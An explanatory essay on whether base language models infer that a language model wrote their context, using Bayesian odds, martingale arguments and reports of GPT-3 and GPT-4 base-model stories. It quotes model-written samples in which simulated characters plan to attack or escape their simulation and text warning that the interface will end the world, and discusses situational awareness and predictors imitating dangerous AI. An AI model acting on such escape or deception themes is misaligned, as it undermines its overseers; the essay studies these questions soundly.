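# Do base language models infer that a language model wrote their context?

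## What would it mean for a base model to infer that a language model wrote its text?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the network to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Training on the sentence "The kettle began to sing" means predicting "kettle" from "The", "began" from "The kettle", and so on. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. ChatGPT and Claude run on chat models, which are base models that have been trained further on example dialogues, human preferences or rewards so that they answer as an assistant by default. This further training is called post-training.

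To generate text with a base model, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text so far, and feeds the longer text back in for the next prediction. The text the model is given at each step is its context. After a few hundred rounds, most of the context may be the model's own output, and no label marks which parts the model wrote. During training, by contrast, a base model generates no text, so it never influences its own prompts. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, makes this point central to its account of these systems.

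There is also a slower loop, through the web. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* gives an example in which a model finds a good way to explain a formula, people take the explanation from their chats and use it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those pages. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that the more machine-written text the training data contain, the higher the prior probability that a machine wrote any given article. A new model can therefore learn what older models' text looks like, but its training data contain no examples of its own.

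### The model and its characters

Sampled text usually contains one or more speakers, such as a narrator, a columnist, or two people arguing on a forum. *Simulators* distinguishes these characters from the network by comparing the network to the laws of physics. The laws of physics govern a student taking an exam, but a wrong answer shows a gap in the student's knowledge, not a flaw in the laws of physics. Likewise, the network is a rule for continuing text, which janus calls a "simulator", and the characters it simulates are "simulacra". Several simulacra can share a scene and want opposite things, and they disappear when the scene changes.

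On this view, a base model has no fixed identity. If it writes "I am a language model", that sentence describes a character, just as "I am a nurse in Leeds" would.

Chat models are typically post-trained only on the assistant's side of a dialogue. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) argues that this breaks the symmetry between the Assistant and every other character. But it calls the simulator view a natural one for models that have had only pretraining, and that view is the starting point here too.

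*Situational awareness in Large Language Models*, an early post on how far such models are aware of what they are, also distinguishes between what the network infers and what a character infers. It allows that awareness could arise in the network itself if it helped to predict the next token, but doubts that this is likely. The doubt seems better founded for the inference that this particular network wrote a page than for the inference that some machine did. Recognizing machine text helps to predict the rest of the page, since such text has distinctive patterns and the training data contain plenty of it. But the network wrote none of the pages it was trained on, so inferring that it was the author would never have been useful in training.

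### The odds of a machine author

Hubinger and colleagues describe a good predictor as something that works backwards from text to causes. Whatever produced the page is hidden: a place, a date, a writer with a certain education and a certain mood. The page is evidence about all of it, and the next-token probabilities reflect the causes that best fit the page so far. Who or what wrote the text is one more hidden cause. To say that a base model infers machine authorship is to say that its predictions shift towards what would follow if a machine had written the context. Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift for an ideal predictor:

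posterior odds of machine authorship = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, with M for "a machine wrote this", H for "a person wrote this" and x for the text,

P(M | x) / P(H | x) = [P(M) / P(H)] × [P(x | M) / P(x | H)]

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the text if a machine wrote it, divided by its probability if a human wrote it. Taking the natural logarithm turns the product of the per-token ratios into a sum, so each token adds a small amount of evidence, measured in nats.

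As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model starts by giving machine authorship a probability of 1 in 1,000. The prior odds are 1 to 999, and the natural logarithm of 999 is about 6.9, so it takes about 6.9 nats of evidence to make the odds even. If each token, given the ones before it, is on average 0.02 nats (about 2 per cent) more probable as machine writing, the odds are even after about 345 tokens, which is less than a page of print. Another 345 tokens bring them to roughly a thousand to one in favour of a machine. Starting from a probability of 1 in a million would only double the evidence needed for even odds, to 13.8 nats, or about 690 tokens.

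The inference depends on the ratio between the text's probability if a language model wrote it and its probability if a person did. Being easy to predict is not enough, because a text may be just as easy to predict on the assumption that a person wrote it, as the Declaration of Independence is. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) found that Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct predicted memorised famous texts like this one with very little uncertainty, but still answered that it had not written them. G. interprets the model's authorship judgements as an implicit likelihood-ratio test, though the evidence is correlational and G. did not locate a circuit that performs the test.

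The formula can apply even if a base model doesn't store the figure 1 in 1,000 anywhere. An experimenter sees the model's next-token probabilities. For an ideal predictor, these are a weighted average of the probabilities for what a machine would write next and for what a person would write next, where the weights are the probabilities of M and H. When the probabilities of M and H change, the next-token probabilities change too.

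Bylines make such a shift easy to see. Hubinger and colleagues had text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, write an article on the future of AI, and the text ended by crediting "an AI writer". When the byline came at the top, before any of the article, the model filled in "Sophia". The evidence is not clean, because the model had some post-training, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI, and a byline at the end of an article could itself be a sign of machine-written text. It is still the right kind of comparison, since it has the model name the author both before and after the text.

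### When the text is the model's own

Sampling adds a complication, because a model can treat its own random choice as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model is trained on the record of an expert who always knew where the prize was and always opened that box. The model must then choose a box without being told where the prize is. If it randomly picks box 1, it then predicts with certainty that the prize is there, because in its training data a choice of box 1 always went with a prize in box 1.

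The solution is to treat self-generated tokens as interventions, which carry no information about hidden causes, so the factor P(x | cause) for those tokens drops out of the calculation. An ordinary base model cannot do this because sampled and supplied tokens look alike in its context. Ortega and colleagues take the hidden cause to be the human writer's intentions or emotional state, but it could equally be authorship. A chance run of machine-like phrases raises the odds of a machine author, which makes more such phrases likely.

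But over many trials of the box example, the model becomes certain of box 1 half the time and of box 2 the other half, so its average belief does not change. The same would be true of authorship for a perfectly consistent Bayesian predictor that sampled text directly from its own probabilities. Its belief in machine authorship would rise in some runs and fall in others, but the average would stay at the prior. The steady rise over 345 tokens assumed text that is more probable as machine writing, and a model that writes convincingly as a person does not produce such text.

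Samples push the odds steadily in one direction only if they differ from what the model predicts human authors would write. Sampling settings can cause this difference by distorting the probabilities. It can also arise if the model is better at detecting flaws in text than at avoiding them. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that it will be, because some things, such as the factors of a very large number, are far easier to check than to produce.

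### A machine, a language model, this model

People often conflate the claims that a machine wrote the text, that a language model wrote it, and that this particular model wrote it. Each claim is narrower than the one before, so evidence for the first may not support the third.

Hubinger and colleagues remark that the record of an exceptionally strong chess game would have been evidence of brilliant human players in 1990, but by 2022 it was almost certainly evidence of a machine. That machine is presumably a chess engine, though, not a language model.

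If a web page contains the sentence "As an AI language model, I cannot give medical advice" and is not quoting or parodying a model, a language model wrote that sentence. The phrase does not identify which model, because many chat models have used it. A base model that gives the phrase a high probability has learned it from other models' output.

A text that reads just like the model's own work doesn't establish the narrowest claim, that this particular model wrote it, because another writer could have produced the same kind of text. G. had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct judge whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. It assigned a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own summaries, and about the same probability to having written those from the corresponding base model. It was identifying text of a kind that it could have produced.

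In the formula, the ratio now compares "this model wrote it" with "some other language model wrote it", so anything all language models have in common cancels out. Suppose the text makes a machine author 90 per cent probable, a machine author is 90 per cent likely to be a language model, and ten models are equally good candidates. The probability that this particular model wrote the text is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8 per cent. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reflects this difference in its design. Ten models first say yes or no to whether they wrote a sample, and in a separate task they name its author from a list of all ten, where guessing succeeds 10 per cent of the time.

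The difference also matters for safety. A model might predict itself because it has the information that it generated the input, or because its own authorship is a likely explanation of the input. Hubinger and colleagues consider both problems minor. Any output is a correct prediction of what the model will output, so nothing constrains the predictions and the model becomes useless, which gives developers a strong reason to fix it. Hubinger and colleagues worry more about the broader inference that *some* AI wrote the text, because a capable predictor might then produce what a dangerous AI would write.

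### Inferring and saying

When a character in a sampled story announces that everyone in the town is simulated, the network may be giving high probability to machine authorship. It may equally be continuing a science-fiction story of a kind that human authors have often written. Some real people believe that they live in a simulation, so a faithful predictor of people will produce characters who believe it too. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company run by sampling interviews with a simulated Bill Gates, who could work out from the questions alone that his answers are steering a company. His reasoning would be part of the prediction of what Gates would say.

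Conversely, a base model can infer that a language model wrote its text even when nobody in the text says so. Suppose a base model is continuing a recipe blog narrated by a grandmother in Bologna. As its context fills up with its own sentences, its probabilities shift towards the stock phrases of machine-written recipes. The model has then made an inference in the sense defined above, although the narrator is still a grandmother and never mentions computers.

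Experiments on a chat model suggest that what a model says about who wrote a text and what its predictions reflect about authorship also depend on partly separate activity inside the network. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct becomes less uncertain when it continues its own text, and if asked it can also report that somebody else supplied the opening of its answer. G. and Lindsey transplanted internal activity between prompts and divided the effect into two parts. The part that lay along the network's representations of surprise and uncertainty did not change the model's answer about who wrote the opening, but the rest reversed it. Base models may differ in this respect, but the result is a reason not to treat what a model says as a measure of what its predictions reflect. *Situational awareness in Large Language Models* describes talking to a model as a reasonable way to study its awareness so long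 as it is not yet deceptive. That advice suits a chat model, which has one default speaker, but with a base model it is unclear whom one is talking to.

### What could count as evidence

Statements by characters are the most striking evidence, but also the weakest. At best they show that such statements are probable outputs of a model in a given context. They would bear on whether the model infers authorship only if they became more frequent as model-written text replaced human text on the same subject and in the same genre.

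Direct questions, such as who wrote a passage or what the speaker is, can show that a model can use information about authorship in its answers. These tests need human-written passages as a control, and the results depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work on whether models recognise their own output. One team found some ability, another found no consistent ability and saw models pick the answer they rated best, and a third found that results varied between models.

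Testing a base model alongside the chat model made from it can show at which stage of training an ability appears. But a low score for the base model is hard to interpret, because base models continue documents and may not treat a question as something to answer.

Measurements that compare how a model predicts its own output with how it predicts other text fit the definition most closely, because they examine the predictions and don't require a character to say anything. In principle, they could even support the claim that a model singles out its own text. The comparison texts would then have to come from models so similar that the model could not distinguish its own text from theirs just by recognizing text as machine-written.

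## What have characters in base-model text said about being simulated?

Characters who suspect that something is writing them appeared early in people's experiments with base models. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users in 2020, and janus, who later wrote *Simulators*, spent hundreds of hours with it. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, which introduces a collection of janus's essays, traces this work from AI Dungeon, a game that ran on GPT-3, to a writing tool that janus built for the model. Many readers first heard of the results from Scott Alexander's blog post *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (2022).

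### Stories from GPT-3

Alexander reports that, with the right prompt, GPT-3 could produce stories whose characters slowly realise that some sort of fiction engine is writing them, and sometimes make good guesses about what it is. According to janus, this happens most often after the model makes a mistake. In Alexander's example, a character in a story set in the Victorian era takes out her mobile phone. The other characters begin to discuss the inconsistencies in their world and wonder whether they are in a dream or a simulation.

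Alexander describes a pattern, but he doesn't reproduce any Victorian story or say how many stories took this turn. He also calls the model simply GPT-3, a name that by 2022 covered both the original base model and post-trained versions. Even if the story went exactly as he describes, "We are in a dream or a simulation" is about the world inside the story, and people have written plenty of stories in which it is true. The line can't support the claim that a machine wrote the text without a comparison with human-written context, and it has no bearing on the two narrower claims.

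Alexander does print parts of another story, which he introduces as the closest he has seen characters come to working out that they are in GPT-3 specifically. The prompt came from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. In the model's continuation, Professor Quirrell explains "Dittomancy", the art of making magical books that contain endless possible worlds. One variety, "Variant Extrusion", produces a book that holds "an entire collection of possible narrative branches" at once. Tom Riddle used such methods to create spirits that are self-aware only on the page, where they argue and compete. Then a slide in Quirrell's presentation starts to type itself, describing a "nonsense machine" that tells stories in which events come before their causes. Harry guesses that the paper creates a universe as he reads it, and Quirrell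 seems pleased.

Harry and Quirrell are discussing a kind of book, though it clearly resembles a language model. Quirrell comes nearest to applying the idea to the two of them when he warns Harry that "part of you has dreamed the universe into existence", but that makes Harry the dreamer, not a character someone else is writing. The "nonsense machine" gives slight support to the claim that a machine wrote the text. Nothing in the passage points to a model that learned from human writing and predicts it word by word, so the passage doesn't support either of the narrower claims.

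Alexander calls the passage a "rigged demo". Janus produced many continuations over a long period and chose a favourite, and Alexander quoted the parts he thought were best. He considers GPT-3's repetition loops, some of which end in a remark about GPT-2, a more genuine case of the model getting it right.

### Loom

The tool janus used for this is called Loom. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) sets out the idea behind it, describing a language model as a "multiverse generator" because any opening has many possible continuations. Ordinary sampling follows only one of them, while Loom generates several and keeps them all as branches of a tree.

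A person using Loom reads the branches and picks one to continue. They can also cut a branch off partway, edit it, or go back to an earlier fork. Loom then sends the chosen text to the model, which produces the next set of branches. When janus used Loom with the GPT-4 base model, for example, each step offered four continuations of 100 tokens.

The model may have written every sentence of a Loom story while a person decided where the story went. Repeated choices can take a story to places it would seldom reach without them. The chosen text also becomes the model's context, so if the person keeps choosing slightly strange branches, the model has more and more strangeness to continue.

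Janus made the essay *Language Ex Machina* in Loom with code-davinci-002, a base model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generation. The prompt was only a heading, "Natural Language as Executable Code", and the mark that opens a quotation. Janus made a few small edits and says the choices made in Loom had "something like a destination in mind", a set of ideas that later went into *Simulators*. Early in the essay, the narrator admits to an obsession with how "a string of text can talk about itself". The essay later describes a neural network that takes in a text, gives a probability to each word in its vocabulary, picks one at random and adds it to the input.

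That is a fair outline of how code-davinci-002 produced the essay, so the text is about language models in a way that the Harry Potter story is not. But the narrator speaks as a person who builds language models, calling the network "my model", naming it Echo, and explaining the reasons for its design. Another line, which janus quotes in the introduction, comes closer to saying that a language model wrote the essay, presenting it as "an intelligence dreaming about its own powers and possibilities". Since janus was steering towards the subject, the line shows that code-davinci-002 could write such a sentence, but not that it would have done so without that steering.

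*loom*, the documentation for the Loom tool, also includes model-written text that describes Loom as an attempt to make a language that is "itself a writer". A human author would also be writing about Loom at that point, though, because Loom is the manual's subject.

### The AI Safety Camp notes on code-davinci-002

Kanad Chakrabarti's *Situational awareness example* (2023) records a more deliberate attempt to get characters to realise that they were in a simulation. His group at AI Safety Camp, a programme of volunteer research projects, was exploring base models with tools like Loom. He found that the realisation was sometimes easy to produce by accident with code-davinci-002, but not always easy to produce on purpose.

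Prompts worked fairly reliably when they mentioned simulation outright, named a film about it such as *The Matrix*, or used characters from little-known science fiction. Chakrabarti borrowed Trurl and Klapaucius, two robot inventors from Stanisław Lem's stories, and Blueshell and Greenstalk from a novel by Vernor Vinge.

In the prompt with Lem's robots, Trurl announces in the first line that the two of them are simulated, and Klapaucius asks what this implies and what mischief they might do to probe the edges of the simulation. The prompt contains the discovery, so the continuations can only show how the characters respond to it. In one, Trurl proposes to attack the simulation, Klapaucius objects that success would wipe out everything they know, and they agree to go ahead. In another, they discuss reverse engineering their situation to find a means of escape. A third turns into a game with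 chapter headings and then into invented physics, which Chakrabarti suspects is an imitation of Lem's style and largely memorised. He also passed some of the base model's output to ChatGPT running GPT-4, which produced an orderly list of seven experiments for probing a simulation. This list is not evidence about the base model, because a chat model wrote it after being asked for examples.

The prompt with Vinge's characters is more informative because it does not mention simulation. Blueshell tells Greenstalk about a lawsuit on behalf of everyone who might have lived in the future, against the people of the 2020s who designed the AI that ended life on Earth. On one major branch the characters worked out that they were in a simulation, and then mostly argued over whether they really were and what reasons the AI running it might have. Another branch seemed to apply the philosopher Nick Bostrom's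 simulation argument to the court case. (Bostrom argues that if advanced civilisations run many simulations of people like us, we are probably in one.)

Here the characters raised the idea themselves and said that an AI was simulating them, so this case is stronger evidence than the Harry Potter story that the model inferred machine authorship. It is still weak evidence, because the prompt had already put an AI powerful enough to end all life into a far-future story, and an AI that runs the world is a small extension of that premise. The characters also argue about an AI that holds power inside their universe, and they don't suggest that a text-predicting program is writing their lines.

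Chakrabarti noticed that characters who mentioned being simulated often did not discuss it again, let alone act on it, without further prompting or heavy pruning of branches. He called this the "so what?" problem and thought that base models' tendency to jump around, particularly at high temperature, might explain it. The pattern counts slightly against reading such remarks as signs of a settled inference. A remark dropped after a line or two looks more like one unlikely sample, because an inference that the context was machine-written should have kept affecting the model's predictions. So should an inference that the text was a simulation story, since characters in those stories seldom discover that they are simulated and then change the subject.

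Chakrabarti wrote that calling the sessions experiments would convey "an unreasonable confidence in their rigour or reproducibility", and he described his observations as "weak hunches". He left the material out of the post it was meant for because it was not conclusive enough.

### Impressions of the GPT-4 base model

OpenAI gave only selected researchers access to the base model behind GPT-4. *Impressions from base GPT-4* is a thread on the forum LessWrong in which a user asked people who had tried the model for their views. Janus answered with notes taken mostly from chat messages, and was still waiting at the time for OpenAI's permission to share any of the model's output.

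In janus's first long session, the prompt described GPT models and had the model write in janus's voice. The text reconstructed the main ideas of *Simulators*. It contained hints about its own origin, but no passage in which the model seemed to address the reader. Janus had probably steered away from such passages to keep the text on its planned subject, and was fairly sure that some of the branches janus didn't take would soon have led to a story about GPT having written the text.

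In notes from later use, janus reports that text written in Loom tended to start describing itself and Loom, although nobody had introduced either idea except by choosing branches. This happened sooner than with earlier base models. If the text became slightly incoherent, the model often wrote a passage scolding the user for letting it generate such gibberish, then ended the document. At other times it wrote what janus calls "ominous warnings" that the user was playing with cursed technology that understood itself, or should never have built this interface because it was going to end the world.

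The scoldings could support the claim that a machine wrote the text, because a complaint about *generating* gibberish implies a generator. The descriptions of Loom could support the narrower claim that a language model wrote it, since Loom is a tool for writing with language models. But janus acknowledges that the choice of branches favoured interesting, consistent text, and that this often led towards situational awareness.

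Janus's notes also suggest that the model could bring up Loom because it guessed that janus wrote the opening, without inferring that a language model wrote any of it. Given more than a couple of carefully written paragraphs, the GPT-4 base model was good at inferring who janus was, and it tended to assume that the text came from LessWrong. Janus writes about GPT and publishes stories made in Loom. Reynolds and McDonell had described their interface in early 2021, early enough for GPT-4's training data to include it.

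There is even some evidence against the claim that the model recognised itself as the author. Janus found that it usually took the date to be 2020 or 2021, before GPT-4 existed. If it had inferred that a large language model was writing, GPT-3 would have been the natural candidate.

When janus gave the GPT-4 base model text from a chat model, its output often became repetitive and predictable, like a chat model's. Dull prose by a human writer had the same effect, which suggests that the model was matching the text's style rather than identifying its author.

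*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on how far ahead language models plan, reports that larger models "often become aware that they are a LLM generating text". It attributes this to generated text drifting away from the training data until a model can tell the two apart. In the comments, one reader was quite sceptical and asked for examples. Another reported having had the same experience, at first while choosing branches without meaning to steer the text that way, but was not allowed to share the larger model's output. The explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Drift would give a model evidence that its text did not come from the usual human sources, but the model could not use drift to identify which machine had written the text unless each model drifted in its own recognisable way.

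GPT-3, code-davinci-002 and the GPT-4 base model are now old, and secrecy around the GPT-4 base model kept outsiders from checking the most interesting reports. Since Meta released the weights of its Llama 3.1 405B base model in July 2024, anyone with enough hardware has been able to run similar sessions and publish every branch, including the uninteresting ones. But newer models are trained on far more text about language models, and far more text written by them, so a character's remark about being a language model would need an even stricter comparison with human-written text.

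### From a mobile phone to a simulation

Janus explains the Victorian story by the model's uncertainty about its context. According to the *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, a model generally lacks the information to simulate with confidence the one true process behind its context. It has to spread probability over several possible processes. While the story is going well, nearly all the probability is on an ordinary historical tale. Then sampling produces an unlikely token, or the model fails to keep to the period, and a character has a mobile phone. The model cannot delete the phone, so it has to predict what comes next in a document that contains both Victorian London and a phone. Few historical tales contain both, but dream sequences and simulation stories might, so the probability moves to them. A character then remarks that something is wrong with the world, because that is what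 characters in such stories do.

Bayes' rule shows what this does to the odds of a machine author. The figures in the table are invented.

| What is producing the text | Probability before the phone | Chance of a phone appearing | Probability after the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writing a realistic Victorian story | 98% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.7% |
| A person writing a dream or simulation story | 1.8% | 1 in 1,000 | 85.8% |
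| A machine writing a realistic Victorian story and making mistakes | 0.2% | 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% |

The probability of machine authorship rises almost fiftyfold, so the model has inferred machine authorship in the sense used here. But the talk of simulation comes from the second row, where the author is human. If the model assigned all its probability to the third row, where the author is a language model, the most likely continuation would be more Victorian story with more mistakes, and no character would notice anything wrong. A character who says "none of this is real" is therefore a sign that the model has attributed the phone to a human author's intention. Alexander reports that janus gives the same account, in which the model infers why a person would have written such a thing.

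The remark about simulation then becomes part of the context and makes the second row even more probable. This resembles the box example from Ortega and colleagues, in which a model treats its own random choice as evidence.

Some observations of later models fit this account. Chakrabarti writes that characters often ask whether they are in a simulation after oddities have accumulated in the text. In *Impressions from base GPT-4*, janus quotes another user, Gaspode, who found that code-davinci-002 glossed over contradictions until they became too obvious or numerous, then worked them into a more surreal story. The GPT-4 base model did this less. Unless the story accounted for a flaw, the model tended to break off or continue abnormally, and the scoldings are part of this pattern. The researcher gwern suggested in reply that it made much sharper predictions than earlier models because it was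 trained on more or better text, and so drew more from every detail of a prompt. When the mistakes are not the kind a novelist would plant, a stronger model may give less probability to a dream story and more to the third row of the table, or to some other source of garbled text.

With the GPT-4 base model, janus observed that text began to describe itself sooner when it was coherent. This fits less well with mistakes being the main cause, because coherent text should then have delayed it. Perhaps mistakes are one cause, and another is a person repeatedly choosing well-made text because it is becoming interesting.

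### Stories about simulations

Chakrabarti also gives a simpler explanation. The training data are full of films, novels and philosophy about simulated worlds, so it is not very surprising that many conversations between characters turn to that subject. He suggests that the characters' discovery that they are simulated may be a broad "attractor", which text drifts into from many different starting points. On this account, the model can produce the discovery without first making a mistake or inferring anything about who is writing.

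The prompts that worked best for him support it. *The Matrix* leads to talk of simulation because it is about a simulated world, and the little-known characters tend to discuss what interested their authors. In one of Lem's stories, Trurl builds a miniature artificial kingdom for a deposed tyrant, and Klapaucius is appalled because its subjects can really suffer. A model trained on that story would need little prompting to have the two discuss whether they are artificial themselves.

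The two explanations are compatible, and the one from mistakes depends on the one from genre. A phone in Victorian London leads the model to write about a simulation only because its training data contain simulation stories. If mistakes matter, characters should doubt their world more often in a Victorian story with a phone than in the same story without one. If only genre matters, the phone should make little difference, and how often characters doubt their world should depend on the story's subject and cast. Neither Alexander nor Chakrabarti gives counts that would test these predictions.

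Neither explanation requires the model to infer that a machine wrote its text. In a 2026 post on what it calls the persona selection model, Anthropic compares language models to authors who can simulate a vast range of characters. An author can write a character who doubts that he is real without sharing that doubt.

### What readers bring to the text

Some commenters on Alexander's post thought the Harry Potter passage needed no explanation. One complained that nearly every paragraph hints at a meaning and leaves the reader to complete the thought, and that people who enjoy this style then claim GPT-3 is showing self-awareness. Another pointed out that Harry only repeats what Quirrell has just told him. A third traced the word "Dittomancy" to the webcomic *Erfworld*, where it is a magical discipline concerned with making copies.

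The objection is strong against this passage. Alexander had told his readers beforehand that the characters would come close to working out that they were in GPT-3, and without that introduction the scene reads as fantasy about enchanted books. The objection has less force against Chakrabarti's lawsuit story, where the characters argue openly about whether an AI is simulating them, or against janus's report of scoldings about generated gibberish, because those texts need little interpretation. Readers may still add the step from a statement in the text to a belief about its author.

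One commenter said a text would be more convincing if it included a correct prediction of how GPT-3 would answer a particular prompt. This would connect the text's description of the model to the model's actual behaviour, and if other models answered the prompt differently, it could even support the claim that GPT-3 wrote the text. Nothing that Quirrell, Trurl or Blueshell said can be checked in this way.

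## How much of this could sampling and selection produce?

The stories from GPT-3 and its successors lack a baseline. To judge whether a character's remark about being simulated means anything, we need to know how often such remarks would appear by chance, and how much more often they would appear after a person has chosen among the branches. Basic probability theory answers both questions for an idealised model, and helps identify what could push real text towards talk of machine authorship.

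### The average does not drift

A short proof shows why a consistent Bayesian predictor's belief in machine authorship stays at its prior on average. If π is the probability of a machine author, the predictor's probability for the next token x is the mixture

q(x) = π p_M(x) + (1 − π) p_H(x)

where p_M(x) and p_H(x) are the probabilities of x if the author is a machine or a person. Once x has joined the context, Bayes' rule changes π to

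π′ = π p_M(x) / q(x)

At temperature 1, the program draws x with probability q(x). Summing over all possible tokens, the expected value of π′ is

Σ q(x) × π p_M(x) / q(x) = π Σ p_M(x) = π

because q(x) cancels and the probabilities p_M(x) add up to 1. Mathematicians call a quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, a martingale. The same argument applies at every later token, so the expected probability of machine authorship after 500 tokens is still the starting value.

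For example, suppose that π is 1%, and that a stock phrase comes next with probability 30% in machine writing and 10% in human writing. The model produces the phrase 10.2% of the time, and π then rises to 2.9%. The other 89.8% of the time, π falls to 0.78%. Weighted by these frequencies, the average of the two results is 1%, the same as the starting value.

A single run can therefore drift to near certainty that a machine is writing. If the two kinds of writing differ enough and the runs are long enough, about 1 run in 100 will end there, and the rest will end near certainty that a person is writing.

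By Doob's inequality, an unselected run that starts at a probability of 1% has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%. From a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, the limit is 0.2%. Suppose each run stops when it first reaches 50%, or at some maximum length if it never does. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard theorem about such stopping rules to text generation. If the decision to stop depends only on the text so far and the length has a limit, stopping does not change a martingale's average. For runs that start at 1%, the average probability at the stopping point is therefore still 1%. If a fraction f of the runs stopped at 50% or more, they alone would contribute at least f × 50% to that average, so f cannot exceed 2%.

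Zhu and colleagues also prove a martingale result of their own, which holds for any model sampled at temperature 1, Bayesian or not. They take the difference at each step between the sampled token and the model's probabilities, and show that the running total averages zero. Their measurements on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters matched the theory. But this only means that a model produces each token as often as its own probabilities imply. If a model gives talk of simulation far more probability than human authors would, it will produce far too much of it, and the running total will still average zero. The result about authorship needs the stronger assumption that the model's predictions come from a consistent mixture.

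### What a person adds by choosing

Some branches will contain striking lines even if the model infers nothing. Suppose each branch independently has a 1% chance of containing one. A person who reads ten branches at each of twenty points reads 200 branches, and the chance of seeing at least one striking line is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The table gives this chance for other invented cases.

| Chance of a striking line in one branch | One branch at each of 20 points | Four branches at each point | Ten branches at each point |
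|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 18% |

Branches that share a context are not really independent, so striking lines will tend to cluster, and the chance of seeing at least one is somewhat lower than these figures. But twenty points is a short session. Someone who reads 10,000 branches over several months is almost certain to see a line with only a 1 in 1,000 chance per branch.

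Choosing branches can also change what the model infers. In the stock phrase example, each appearance of the phrase triples the odds of a machine author, so five in a row raise π from 1% to 71%. Without selection, the chance of five in a row is about 1 in 29,000. If a person sees ten branches at each step and always picks one with the phrase when there is one, the chance rises to about 22%. The model updates correctly by Bayes' rule each time, and by the end it has inferred machine authorship in the sense used here, from evidence that the person's choices supplied.

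This makes a story written in Loom hard to interpret even if its author reports every choice along the published path. To interpret it, readers need to know how many branches the author read, including those in other stories the author abandoned because nothing interesting happened.

### Temperature and inserted text

The proof works only if q(x) cancels, which requires the program to sample from the model's own probabilities. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a common phrase has probability 90% in machine writing and 60% in human writing, and π is again 1%. At temperature 0.5, the program picks the phrase about 70% of the time instead of 60%. The expected value of π then rises to 1.12% in one step, and the rise would compound if every step were like this one.

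The direction of the effect depends on which words the temperature setting makes more likely. In the earlier example, the machine-like phrase was the less likely choice, so a temperature of 0.5 would lower the expected value of π to 0.81%. A low temperature pushes a model towards inferring a machine author only if machine-like wording is also the most probable. That is plausible for bland, repetitive prose, but less so for a character's announcement that the world is a simulation. Top-k and top-p sampling, which discard the least likely tokens, break the cancellation in the same way.

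Text that a person types in need not follow the model's probabilities. A prompt sets the starting value of π, and the 2% limit applies only to what the model writes afterwards. A run is no longer unselected if the person makes even small repairs, such as restarting a document that the model ended early or replacing a dull sentence with a better one.

### Do real models predict as Bayesians?

Even at temperature 1 and with no one selecting outputs, average π can drift if the model's predictions are inconsistent. The important case is a model that is better at noticing mistakes than at avoiding them, as Hubinger and colleagues suspect. Suppose a model makes a certain kind of slip in 5% of passages, but when it reads a slip back, its predictions change as if people made that slip in 1% of passages and machines in 20%. If π starts at 1%, it rises to about 17% after a slip and falls to 0.81% after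 a passage without one. Average π would stay at 1% if the model slipped in only 1.2% of passages, as a consistent model would. Because it slips in 5%, average π rises to 1.6% after one passage and keeps rising.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models for inconsistent predictions, using data simple enough to have a known right answer. In one experiment, they gave a model the results of 50 flips of a biased coin and had it generate more. The generated flips give no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian predictor's forecast for a much later flip, averaged over many runs, should equal its forecast for the next one. If the average changes, the model's own output has shifted its predictions, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

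They compared several models, from GPT-3 and Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, with a reference Bayesian predictor. When the models generated 25 coin flips, most stayed within the range expected of the reference predictor, and GPT-4 was the main exception. When they generated 100, they fell outside the range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed to match the reference predictor in the main setting, and GPT-3.5 departed from it in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed to match it on invented patient records that linked a symptom to a disease.

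On the coin flips, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain GPT-3's advantage. If so, base models are closer to the baseline than chat models, but the three models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

The effect of length matters more for stories, which run to hundreds of tokens. Falck and colleagues point out that if a model has a small probability p of departing from Bayesian prediction at each step, the chance that it has departed at least once after m steps is 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is 1%, this chance is 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100, but nobody knows the right value of p for fiction.

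These models are old, and later work has weakened the conclusion but not reversed it. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail exact tests of Bayesian prediction, and measure how much these failures worsen the predictions. After 256 examples of a two-symbol sequence, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters needed only 0.020 and 0.011 bits more per prediction, respectively, than an ideal Bayesian predictor. Their predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to a simple extrapolation of the frequencies so far, especially when they had seen few examples.

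An error of 0.02 bits is negligible for a single prediction. But if every token in a story had an error of that size, and all the errors pointed towards a machine author, they would add up to 10 bits over 500 tokens, enough to bring odds of 1 to 1,000 roughly to even. Ruling out drift would therefore require measuring the direction of the errors as well as their average size.

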